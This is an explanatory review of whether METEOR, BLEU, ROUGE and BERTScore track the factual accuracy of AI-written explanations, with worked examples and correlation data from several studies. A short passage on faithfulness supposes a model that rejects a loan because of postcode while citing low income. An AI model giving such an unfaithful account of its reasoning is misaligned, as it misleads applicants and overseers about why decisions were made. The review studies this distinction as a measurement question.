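# Do METEOR and similar word-overlap scores track the factual accuracy of AI-written explanations, and what do fact-based metrics add?

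## What METEOR measures and what makes an explanation factually adequate

METEOR (Metric for Evaluation of Translation with Explicit ORdering) scores a text by the words it shares with a reference, which is a trusted text, usually written by a person. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed it for machine translation, where hiring bilingual judges for every new version of a system is slow and costly. Researchers have since applied it to other kinds of text, including explanations written by language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). An explanation here is a text that gives the reasons for an answer, verdict, prediction or recommendation. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark on mismatches between the sound and picture of a video, still uses METEOR to compare models' explanations with reference explanations.

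Readers of a METEOR score mostly want to know whether the explanation is right, and it isn't obvious that the score shows this. A translation and its reference start from the same sentence, so they should have the same content. But two good explanations of one verdict can use different facts, and a bad explanation can use the same words as a good one. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 papers on fact-checking with language models, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) conclude that scores of this kind capture similarity and do not measure factual correctness. A score can still track something it does not measure, as height tracks age among schoolchildren, but data are needed to establish whether METEOR tracks factual accuracy.

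### How METEOR computes a score

METEOR first pairs up the words of the two texts in three passes. The first pass pairs identical words. The second strips the endings from the remaining words and pairs those with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer". The third looks up the words still unpaired in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms, and pairs two words if any sense of one is a synonym of any sense of the other. Banerjee and Lavie call this last pass a poor man's synonym detection, because it ignores which sense the writer meant. Each word can belong to only one pair. If the two texts are written one above the other and a line joins the words in each pair, some of the lines may cross. When several sets of pairs are equally large, METEOR keeps the one with the fewest crossings.

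Call the number of pairs m, the length of the model's text c and the length of the reference r, all in words. Then:

- precision P = m / c, the share of the model's words that have a partner in the reference
- recall R = m / r, the share of the reference's words that have a partner in the model's text
- F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

F is an average of precision and recall that leans heavily towards recall. Banerjee and Lavie had an empirical reason for that. When they compared scores for whole translation systems with human ratings, recall alone had a correlation of 0.941 with the ratings and precision alone only 0.752. (Correlation runs from -1 to 1 and says how closely two scores rise and fall together.)

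Next comes word order. METEOR groups the paired words into chunks, each chunk being a run of words that stand side by side, in the same order, in both texts. "The president spoke to the audience" and "the president then spoke to the audience" share two chunks, because "then" breaks the run. The rest is:

- penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / m)³
- score = F × (1 − penalty)

The penalty reaches its maximum of one half when every paired word is a separate run. Because of the cube, it shrinks quickly toward zero as the runs get longer. With several references, METEOR uses the highest score.

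Substituting m, c and r into the formula for F and simplifying gives F = 10m / (c + 9r). An extra word in the model's text adds only 1 to the denominator, while each word of the reference adds 9, so padding lowers the score only slightly. Appending a fabricated ten-word sentence to a perfect copy of a 13-word reference lowers the score from almost 1 to 0.93.

The penalty barely accounts for changes in word order that alter an explanation's meaning. Suppose the reference is "A because B", with six words on each side, and a model writes "B because A". All 13 words match, in three chunks, so the score is 0.99 even though the explanation reverses cause and effect. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism of BLEU, an older metric, in *BERTScore*.

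### BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

Three other scores appear alongside METEOR in most papers. BLEU, also from machine translation, calculates the shares of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the reference, combines them, and lowers the score if the text is too short. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, emphasizes recall by counting how many of the reference's words or word pairs appear in the model's text. The ROUGE-L variant uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as numbers, matches each word to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. METEOR, BLEU and ROUGE are word-overlap metrics, while BERTScore is an embedding-similarity metric.

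Zhang and colleagues built BERTScore to handle paraphrase. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and both BLEU and METEOR rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". But BERTScore gives unrelated texts scores well above zero. In *ProBel* (2026), a study of explanations for propaganda detection, pairing each English reference explanation with a random other one gave a score of 0.63. One model without task-specific training had an English score that looked respectable but was only 0.03 higher.

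These metrics all remain common. Of the studies reviewed in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 31 used METEOR. But comparing scores across papers is risky because METEOR has several versions, and later ones weigh content words and function words differently or add a table of paraphrases. Many papers also don't describe their implementation, including more than 60% of those that used BLEU or ROUGE in the survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024).

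### A false copy and a true paraphrase

An explanation can share more words with the reference than another explanation does and still be less accurate. Suppose the reference is: "The vaccine trial enrolled 400 patients and found no increase in heart attacks." One model copies the sentence but writes "an increase" instead of "no increase". Another writes: "Among the 400 people studied, myocardial infarction was no more common after the injection."

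The false copy shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, in two chunks, so P and R are both 12/13 and F is 0.923. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/12)³, about 0.002, and the score is 0.92. The true paraphrase has 14 words, of which only "the", "400" and "no" occur in the reference, so P is 3/14, R is 3/13 and F is 0.229. Each of the three words is its own chunk, so the penalty is the full 0.5 and the score is 0.11.

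The reference contains two facts: the trial had 400 patients, and it found no increase in heart attacks. Counting facts turns the order around.

| Text | Paired words | Chunks | METEOR | Facts that the reference supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False copy | 12 of 13 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 of 2 |
| True paraphrase | 3 of 14 | 3 | 0.11 | 2 of 2 |

These figures use exact word matches only. METEOR's synonym matching would hardly help the paraphrase, because it pairs single words, and "myocardial infarction" means "heart attack" only as a phrase. The false copy also outscores the paraphrase on other overlap metrics, with 0.92 against 0.22 on ROUGE-L and 0.76 against zero on BLEU.

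The formula doesn't account for which words matter. A copy that harmlessly changes "The vaccine trial" to "A vaccine trial" also scores 0.92, the same as one that changes 400 patients to 40. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), a study of explanations that a model generated from software documents, considered BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore but dropped them, partly because the scores missed errors such as a file limit of "50MB" in place of "500MB" and partly because they penalized valid paraphrases.

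None of this shows how often such cases occur, and the vaccine example was deliberately worded to make METEOR fail. If models that get facts wrong also tend to depart from the reference's wording, METEOR could still distinguish good explanations from bad ones most of the time.

### What factual adequacy means

An explanation is factually adequate to the degree that it states true things and includes the facts it needs. For example, "The vaccine trial enrolled 400 patients" is true, but it doesn't explain why doctors consider the vaccine safe for the heart.

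Fact-based metrics measure both halves. They split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each one, as FActScore does with biographies. Factual precision is the share of the stated facts that a chosen source supports. Factual recall is the share of the reference's facts that the text also states. METEOR uses the same two ratios, but with words instead of facts. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *Unveiling LLM Evaluation Focused on Metrics*, note that a gain in one often comes with a loss in the other, which is why many papers report their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

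*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) uses a current version of this pairing to evaluate justifications of how novel a research idea is. A language model compares each justification with a human-written one and reports the share of the human's arguments that the justification covers, along with the share of the justification's own arguments that neither the related papers nor the idea itself supports.

Whether a text counts as accurate can depend on the chosen source. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. In one example, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and the human-written summary mentions the year 2016, which appears nowhere in the article. The year is correct, so the summary contains an error only when judged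 by the article alone.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) names two standards, reference faithfulness (saying nothing that the reference does not support) and factual correctness (saying nothing false, whether or not the reference mentions it). The difference mattered little in practice for the summarisers of 2020, because over 90 percent of what they added from outside the article being summarised was wrong. Today's models contain far more factual knowledge, so more of their additions are probably true, and a metric that treats every addition as an error will score some good explanations too low.

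Counting facts also doesn't measure how well an explanation connects its facts to its conclusion, and that connection may not be in any source. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which presents 4,568 real claims examined by fact-checking organisations, gives the example of a claim that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February. The evidence shows that 33 percent had been vaccinated by 31 January. A sound justification would be that a jump to 50 percent in a day is unlikely. A strict fact checker could mark that step as unsupported, and a lenient one could accept a bad inference from accurate facts.

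The word "faithfulness" has another common meaning in this field. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. For example, a model might turn down a loan because of the applicant's postcode but cite the applicant's low income as the reason. If the income really is low, every stated fact is true, but the explanation is still unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this distinction as especially important for language models, whose explanations are persuasive whether or not they reflect the model's actual reasoning. Comparing an explanation with a reference text can't show how the model reached its answer, so testing for faithfulness in this sense requires other methods. Factual adequacy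 concerns only what the explanation says about its subject.

### Ranking texts and ranking models

To find out whether METEOR tracks facts, researchers collect human judgements and compute their correlation with METEOR scores. Pearson correlation measures how close a plot of the metric against the human scores comes to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it measures how closely the metric's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering. Neither depends on the absolute level of the scores, so a metric that was always 0.3 too low could still have a perfect correlation.

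The correlation between a metric and human ratings depends heavily on whether each data point is a single text or a model's average over many texts. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR both ways on seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. When each point was a system's average, METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. When each point was a single translation, METEOR's correlation, computed within each system and then averaged, was 0.331. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about 11 percent for single translations.

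The correlation is higher for whole systems than for single sentences because each system's score pooled 920 sentences, so accidents of wording in one sentence largely cancelled out. Judges also disagree about single sentences, but this explains only a small part of the low sentence-level correlation, which rose from 0.331 to 0.365 after a correction for differences between judges. The human ratings averaged adequacy with fluency, so even the system-level figure of 0.964 is not a correlation with accuracy of content alone.

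A reader who wants to know which of two explanations is more accurate needs the correlation for single texts. A developer choosing between two models can use the correlation for models, but only if the errors cancel out, and systematic errors don't. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared three models at writing justifications for fact-checking verdicts. BART, a small model that they had trained on their own data, scored 0.28 by METEOR, and the larger Vicuna scored 0.25. Yet when the researchers read the justifications for 20 claims, they found Vicuna's very good. They attributed its lower score to length, since its justifications averaged 36 words or word pieces, against 21 in the references.

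Length alone can't explain the 11 percent gap. By the formula above, going from 21 to 36 words with the same number of matches lowers F by only 7 percent. BART had also learned the references' phrasing from thousands of examples, which probably explains some of the rest. Averaging over more claims would not have removed the bias, whatever its cause.

METEOR sometimes does well on single texts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, its correlation with human grades was 0.72 over 45 solutions, and the graders didn't know who or what had written each one. The correlation weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for length. This is the best result for METEOR here, probably because the graders used a rubric built on the reference solution, so closeness to the reference was part of what they were grading. Legal writing also has fixed terms that leave less room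 for paraphrase than the vaccine example did. This correlation is evidence that METEOR can track quality, but not that it would catch a wrong fact in an otherwise well-worded solution.

Where people sort texts into categories, such as correct and incorrect, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It takes the observed agreement between two labellers and removes what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

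Suppose two people each label 90 of 100 explanations as correct, and their labels agree on 90 of the 100. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 82 on average. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here, kappa is the actual improvement over chance (0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08) divided by the largest possible improvement (1 − 0.82 = 0.18), or 0.44.

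Human agreement puts a practical limit on how well we can expect a metric to perform. Valjakka and colleagues had two people independently label 300 answers for factual correctness and got a kappa of 0.81, which is high. For verdicts on claims in *AVeriTeC*, one variant of kappa was 0.62, while another that calculates chance agreement differently was 0.50 on the same labels. A kappa value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variant was used and for what task.

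### A study that relied on METEOR alone

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023) show in *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* how easily a word-overlap score can be read as a claim about accuracy. In one experiment, they tested how well language models explain fact-checking verdicts. They gave each model a claim from *AVeriTeC*, the evidence and the correct verdict, asked for a justification, and used METEOR to compare it with the human-written one. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 0.31 with no worked examples in the prompt, 0.33 with one and 0.35 with three. The smallest Llama 2 model, from Meta, scored 0.16 without examples and 0.15 with one.

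From these numbers, they concluded that GPT-3.5 "can provide more concise and accurate justifications" when given examples. They didn't report how many correct facts these justifications contained or how people rated them.

The gap between the two models is believable. Cao and colleagues saw Llama 2 repeating the prompt instead of explaining anything, which deserves a low score by any standard. METEOR is good enough to detect when a model hasn't attempted the task.

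The rise from 0.31 to 0.35 is about what one more shared word per explanation would produce, because with references of about 21 words, each additional matched word raises F by 0.04 to 0.05. Worked examples show a model the length and phrasing of the references, and imitating either could add that word without changing the facts. The justifications may also have become more accurate, but METEOR doesn't separate gains in accuracy from closer matches in length or phrasing.

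Their comparison with earlier work is also flawed. They compare GPT-3.5 with a baseline of 0.11 from *AVeriTeC*, but that system had to find its own evidence and scored zero on every claim for which it found no matching evidence. When given the correct evidence, it scored 0.28. GPT-3.5 received both the correct evidence and the verdict, and it beat 0.28 by 0.03 without examples and by 0.07 with three. The published comparison, however, suggests that GPT-3.5 did about three times as well as the baseline.

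In another experiment in the same study, GPT-3.5 had to supply the evidence from memory. Its evidence scored 0.18 on METEOR, which Cao and colleagues took as a sign that the model had found relevant and credible material. But they also report that it accepted as genuine a letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement, which came from a 2011 satirical article. They found the mistake by comparing the content with a fact-checking site.

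Models that only echo the prompt have become rare since 2023, and so have the large quality gaps between models that METEOR handles well. Reiter (2026) observes in *NLG Evaluation* that current models almost always write fluently and sometimes write better than people. Comparing their texts with a human-written reference therefore works less well than it used to, and evaluators now focus more on accuracy and omissions.

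## Explanations of images: METEOR against 3,566 human-rated explanations

Cao and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with their METEOR scores. Two years earlier, in *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) had collected human ratings for 3,566 model-written explanations, the largest comparison of its kind at the time. METEOR was one of the two best metrics they tested, so their study is the best early evidence in its favour.

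A model answers a question about an image and writes a sentence explaining the answer. Kayser and colleagues used three datasets with human-written reference explanations. VQA-X contains simple questions about photographs, such as which sport some people are playing (tennis, because "they are holding tennis rackets inside the court"). e-SNLI-VE pairs a photograph with a sentence, and the model must decide whether the photograph supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. VCR contains questions about film stills that require common sense, such as what one character is doing to another.

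Kayser and colleagues compared four models. PJ-X and FME write their explanations with LSTMs, a kind of neural network older than the transformers behind today's chatbots. RVT and e-UG use the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. RVT gives GPT-2 only a list of the objects detected in the picture, while e-UG, which Kayser and colleagues built, gives it a much richer representation of the image.

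For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 300 explanations at random from the questions that the model had answered correctly. Crowd workers first answered the question, and the researchers threw out the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The workers then saw the model's explanation and the human-written one, without knowing which was which, and said whether each justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Three workers rated each explanation, and its score is the average. Of the 3,600 explanations, 34 were left without a score because all three workers had answered the question wrongly, which leaves 3,566.

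### The correlations, and why the dataset mattered

These are the Spearman correlations between each metric and the human scores:

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
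| SPICE | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.162 | 0.116 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

(CIDEr and SPICE come from image captioning. CIDEr gives extra weight to rare word sequences, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. BLEURT is a language model trained to score how well one text matches another.)

METEOR (0.288) and BERTScore (0.293) have the highest pooled correlations with human ratings, but Kayser and colleagues call even 0.293 relatively low. Pooling the datasets also slightly inflates the correlations. On average, VQA-X explanations have both the highest human ratings and the highest METEOR scores, and VCR explanations have the lowest of both. So part of METEOR's 0.288 comes from differences between datasets, which don't help in judging an individual explanation. METEOR's correlations within the three datasets average 0.246.

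On VCR, the researchers found no significant correlation for BLEU, ROUGE-L or CIDEr at their strict threshold of p < 0.001. With roughly 1,190 explanations, CIDEr's correlation would have been significant at the more usual 0.05, but those of BLEU and ROUGE-L would not.

Kayser and colleagues think the metrics do worse on VCR because its explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. Almost any good reason for answering "tennis" will mention rackets or a court. But in their example, the question is whether a girl is happy, and one correct explanation for "yes" points to her big smile, while another points to the goal that her team has just scored. In their original wording, the two explanations share only "because", "a" and "her", and by the formula given earlier, either one scores about 0.2 with the other as its reference.

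### Did the raters judge facts?

In the ratings behind these correlations, workers judged whether the explanation justified the answer, not whether it was factually accurate. For example, "Because it's cloudy" may describe the picture accurately but is a weak reason for saying that the sea is rough.

The workers could separately mark an explanation as describing the image incorrectly, not sufficiently justifying the answer, or making no sense. Errors about the image were about equally common on all three datasets, at 20 to 21 percent. Insufficient justification was about twice as common on VCR (31 percent) as on VQA-X (15 percent). Kayser and colleagues didn't correlate the metrics with the "untrue to image" label, which would have directly tested whether the metrics track factual accuracy.

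The models' METEOR scores don't closely follow how often workers marked their explanations as untrue to the image. Workers gave that label to 15.9 percent of e-UG's explanations, 20.4 percent of RVT's, 21.8 percent of FME's and 25.0 percent of PJ-X's. Averaged over the three datasets, e-UG and FME have the same METEOR score, 0.178, although FME's explanations got the label over a third more often. RVT has the lowest METEOR score, 0.164, although its explanations got the label second-least often. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the METEOR averages come from the full test sets, while the ratings come from samples.

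The sample also has no explanations that defend a wrong answer, because the researchers assumed that those are always false. METEOR might give some of them low scores, since an argument for the wrong answer probably uses different words, but this sample can't be used to test that.

### One explanation or a model's average

With a correlation of 0.288, we can infer very little about a single explanation's human rating from its METEOR score. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve and we pick two of the rated explanations at random, the one with the higher METEOR score would also have the higher human rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure would be 65 percent on VQA-X and 54 percent on VCR. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings, which average the scores of three crowd workers on a four-point scale. I still wouldn't want anyone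 to reject an individual explanation because of its METEOR score.

Averaging over hundreds of explanations cancels most of that noise, so METEOR could still be good at ranking models. The averages for the four models show where this works:

| Model | VQA-X: METEOR | VQA-X: raters | e-SNLI-VE: METEOR | e-SNLI-VE: raters | VCR: METEOR | VCR: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 0.221 | 0.715 | 0.196 | 0.689 | 0.118 | 0.651 |
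| RVT | 0.192 | 0.671 | 0.188 | 0.594 | 0.112 | 0.618 |
| FME | 0.204 | 0.632 | 0.156 | 0.585 | 0.173 | 0.585 |
| PJ-X | 0.197 | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.596 | 0.164 | 0.527 |

On VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, e-UG has both the highest human rating and the highest METEOR score. On VCR, the two models with the highest METEOR scores are the two that raters liked least. The ratings of e-UG and PJ-X on VCR differ by 0.124, which is far too large to be chance with 300 explanations each. A developer who used METEOR to choose a model for VCR would have picked FME over e-UG and got worse explanations.

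### A smaller study in which METEOR did badly

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) ran a similar test on explanations written by people. They showed 85 volunteers three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and asked them to explain each one in words. One diagram showed a burglary or an earthquake setting off an alarm. A second group of 56 people rated a selection of the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers dropped the explanations that raters disagreed on, which left 142. They used explanations with top marks on both scales as references.

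METEOR's Spearman correlation was 0.09 with informativeness and 0.21 with clarity, and neither was statistically significant. It was the worst metric in the study for informativeness, where even the simpler single-word BLEU reached 0.31, BERTScore 0.37 and BLEURT 0.39.

Their examples illustrate the near-zero correlation. The explanation "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" has a METEOR score of 0.15 and an informativeness rating of 2. A correct two-sentence explanation of how clouds, rain and a sprinkler make grass wet has the same METEOR score but a rating of 7.

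With 142 texts, the true correlation with informativeness could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.08 to 0.25. That range includes METEOR's results on e-SNLI-VE and VCR but not the 0.438 on VQA-X. Informativeness isn't quite the same as accuracy, because raters judged how relevant the information was. BERTScore did comparatively well in both studies, so its good result in *e-ViL* is more dependable than METEOR's.

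### METEOR as a stand-in for raters

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers look for a substitute. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) advises them to compare any substitute with human ratings before relying on it. It cites only five papers that had studied this comparison for explanations, including the two above.

A low correlation with human ratings can still justify choosing one metric over another, though it is a weak reason to do without human raters. *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (2022), which has models infer general rules from facts, uses METEOR instead of BLEU because METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.29, against 0.24 for BLEU. The paper calls 0.29 relatively high because correlations of 0.14 to 0.19 are typical for dialogue systems.

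*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a master's thesis, mainly examines whether explanations reflect a model's actual reasoning. It measures explanation quality with METEOR and BERTScore instead of human ratings, citing the *e-ViL* correlations. Ambsdorf retrained e-UG several times with different inputs removed. In one variant, the part that writes the explanation received the text of the question and answer but nothing from the picture.

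The blind variant's METEOR score on e-SNLI-VE was 0.1915, against 0.1924 for the full model. On VQA-X the blind variant scored higher, at 0.216 against 0.206. BERTScore barely changed either. But Ambsdorf read some of the explanations and found that the blind variant added information that appeared in neither the image nor the question. For a picture of someone on a horse and the sentence "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette", the full model wrote that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time, while the blind variant wrote that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

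Ambsdorf didn't count such errors or have anyone rate them, so we don't know how common they were. Kayser and colleagues report a similar result in their appendix. They trained GPT-2 on questions and answers alone, and it scored 0.187 on e-SNLI-VE, well above FME and PJ-X, which do use the picture. This is probably because many explanations in this dataset follow a template ("a person cannot be doing X and Y at the same time"), which a model can learn without the picture.

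METEOR scores can also shift when the same model is retrained. In the thesis, Ambsdorf's retrained copy of the full e-UG scored 0.206 on VQA-X, compared with the published 0.221. That difference is nearly as large as the published gap between e-UG and FME.

In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) also chose METEOR and BERTScore because of the *e-ViL* result, but they collected human ratings as well. Training their 470-million-parameter model, OFA-X, on all three datasets together instead of on VCR alone raised its human rating on VCR from 0.689 to 0.773, while METEOR fell from 0.122 to 0.113. A 900-million-parameter version also had a slightly lower BERTScore on VCR than the smaller one (0.795 against 0.798) but a higher human rating (0.778). Plüster and colleagues used BERTScore to decide which versions to send to raters, so without an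 extra check they would have missed the better one.

On e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X got a human rating of 0.857, against 0.689 for e-UG in the earlier study, though its METEOR score was lower (0.186 against 0.196). Part of that rise comes from more generous raters, who gave the human-written references 0.850, where Kayser's raters had given them 0.762. But raters now scored OFA-X about as highly as the references, which is a problem for any metric that rewards closeness to the references. In one example, a closer match to the reference would have made the explanation worse. The picture contradicts the sentence that two puppies drowned, and the reference explanation is "a dog and puppies are not the same", which raters scored at 0.33. OFA-X's explanation was that the dogs can't be walking and drowned at the same time, and raters gave it full marks.

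### Evidence from newer models

All of these image models are older and much smaller than today's systems. Nobody seems to have repeated the *e-ViL* test of METEOR on image explanations in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tasks.

*Defeasible Visual Entailment* (2024) reports human ratings of texts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and LLaVA-1.5, an open model, wrote about images. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with the ratings for both models. The paper suggests that word overlap doesn't suit tasks without a fixed answer, and Kayser and colleagues suspected the same of VCR. Word overlap is better suited to captions, which mostly describe what is visible. In *VCRScore* (2025), a paper on caption metrics, METEOR's Spearman correlations with human ratings were 0.376 and 0.468 on two test sets, close to its result on VQA-X.

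*CUS-QA* (2025) tests short answers to questions about local knowledge, including some about images. The metrics were again less reliable for single answers than for whole systems. Most metrics ranked systems much as people did on text questions, but on image questions the word-overlap metrics' system-level correlations with human ratings fell to around 0.6 to 0.8, and BERTScore's were sometimes negative.

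METEOR's strongest recent result is still on the German legal solutions in *BenGER*. Among the 15 solutions that language models wrote, METEOR's correlation with human grades was 0.78, compared with 0.59 for BERTScore. With so few texts, METEOR's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.92. *BenGER* also compares METEOR with grades from a language-model judge on three much larger collections of model-written answers, where the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.61.

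## Medical and dialogue explanations: expert ratings against similarity scores

A crowd worker can check a sentence about a photograph by looking at the photograph, but checking an explanation of why a rash points to one disease and not another takes medical training, and the explanation may run to several hundred words. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested similarity scores on such explanations in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*. They didn't compute METEOR, so ROUGE-L is the nearest substitute in their results.

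Chen and colleagues collected 1,524 difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and 308 practice questions from Medbullets, a study site for medical students. Each question comes with four or five possible answers and an expert's explanation of why one is right and the others are wrong. These explanations average 632 words for *JAMA* and 413 for Medbullets. The researchers told each model the correct answer and asked it to explain why it was the best one. As in *e-ViL*, no model had to justify a wrong answer, so any errors are in the details of the explanations.

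One wrong detail hardly affects an overlap score when the explanation is hundreds of words long. If a model copied a 413-word reference and changed one drug name, METEOR's F would drop by about 0.002.

### Eleven metrics, five winners

The seven models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, and two smaller models trained on medical text, MedAlpaca and Meerkat. Besides ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT, the researchers used two versions of BARTScore, three CTC scores and three G-Eval scores. BARTScore is another similarity score based on a language model. CTC scores estimate how well the information in an explanation matches the reference or the question. In G-Eval, a language-model judge reads the whole explanation and grades it.

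On Medbullets, five of the seven models came first on at least one metric. GPT-3.5 led on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, Meerkat on BLEURT, PaLM 2 on both versions of BARTScore, and Llama 3 on all three G-Eval scores. MedAlpaca had the highest CTC Consistency score because its outputs contained pieces of the question instead of explanations, and text copied from the question is consistent with it.

ROUGE-L did score MedAlpaca much lower (0.115) than the other six models (0.300 to 0.332), just as METEOR gave a low score to the Llama 2 model that repeated its prompt. Among models that do attempt an explanation, the differences are small and depend on the dataset. GPT-4 scored 0.012 higher than PaLM 2 on Medbullets but 0.013 lower on *JAMA*.

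Chen and colleagues then paid people with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare to rate the explanations that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had written for 30 Medbullets questions. Three people rated each explanation. GPT-4 scored higher on completeness, which means justifying why each answer is right or wrong (3.35 against 2.67), and slightly higher on correctness (4.45 against 4.35) and relevance (4.61 against 4.53). Nine of the eleven metrics also scored GPT-4 higher. The two versions of BARTScore did not, although Chen and colleagues had noticed that PaLM 2's explanations went through the options without saying precisely why each was right or wrong. But this compares only two models, and the raters scored them almost equally on correctness.

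For single explanations, the researchers computed Pearson correlations between each metric and the ratings of GPT-4's 30 explanations:

| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval Coherence | 0.32 | -0.28 | 0.00 |
| G-Eval Consistency | 0.26 | -0.34 | 0.17 |
| G-Eval Relevance | 0.22 | -0.24 | 0.11 |
| BARTScore+ | 0.17 | -0.08 | -0.01 |
| BLEURT | 0.16 | -0.14 | 0.04 |
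| BARTScore++ | 0.13 | -0.20 | 0.00 |
| CTC Consistency | 0.00 | -0.37 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | -0.01 | -0.28 | -0.05 |
| CTC Relevance | -0.05 | -0.27 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | -0.06 | -0.04 | 0.14 |
| CTC Preservation | -0.06 | -0.06 | 0.00 |

The correctness column is the closest so far to a direct test of whether similarity scores track facts. ROUGE-L and BERTScore are both about zero in that column, and the judge does best, at 0.22 to 0.32.

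The sample is only 30 explanations, though, so a correlation must be above about 0.36 or below about -0.36 to be statistically significant. Of the 33 correlations in the table, only CTC Consistency's -0.37 is significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. ROUGE-L's true correlation with correctness could plausibly be anywhere from -0.37 to 0.35, a range that includes the 0.288 METEOR reached on image explanations. All 30 explanations also came from one fairly accurate model, so their correctness may have varied too little for any metric to correlate with it. The table is a reason to distrust similarity scores on medical explanations, but it can't establish that they fail.

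### Conclusions from reversed evidence

A correlation may be low because the metric misses errors, because the raters disagree with each other, or because the texts are all about equally accurate. An experiment that makes texts false on purpose removes most of this ambiguity. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) ran one in *MedMeta* on the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of the same question. These conclusions are a type of text close to explanations.

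They selected 81 published meta-analyses covering 2,250 studies. In one condition, a model received the title of a meta-analysis and the abstracts of the studies it had pooled, and wrote a conclusion. In another, it received abstracts whose findings had been reversed, so that, for example, a drug that had worked in a trial now didn't. A language model had made these reversals, with instructions to keep the study design and stay medically plausible. In a third condition, models received no abstracts and had to rely on memory.

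None of the seven models rejected the reversed evidence. They wrote fluent conclusions from it, and these should score much worse than the conclusions from genuine evidence when compared with the published ones. The table gives the mean BERTScore and the mean grade from a panel of three language-model judges, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Model | BERTScore, genuine | BERTScore, reversed | Judges, genuine | Judges, reversed |
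|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

BERTScore was slightly higher with reversed evidence for five of the seven models, though those differences are within the margin of error. Averaged over all seven, BERTScore was 0.841 with genuine evidence and 0.843 with reversed evidence, while the judges' grade fell from 2.73 to 1.05. Without abstracts, BERTScore was again between 0.830 and 0.850.

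This is stronger evidence than any correlation in Chen and colleagues' table, because the researchers knew which way accuracy had moved and didn't need human ratings to see that BERTScore should have dropped. Each figure is also a mean over 81 conclusions, so BERTScore fails here even after averaging.

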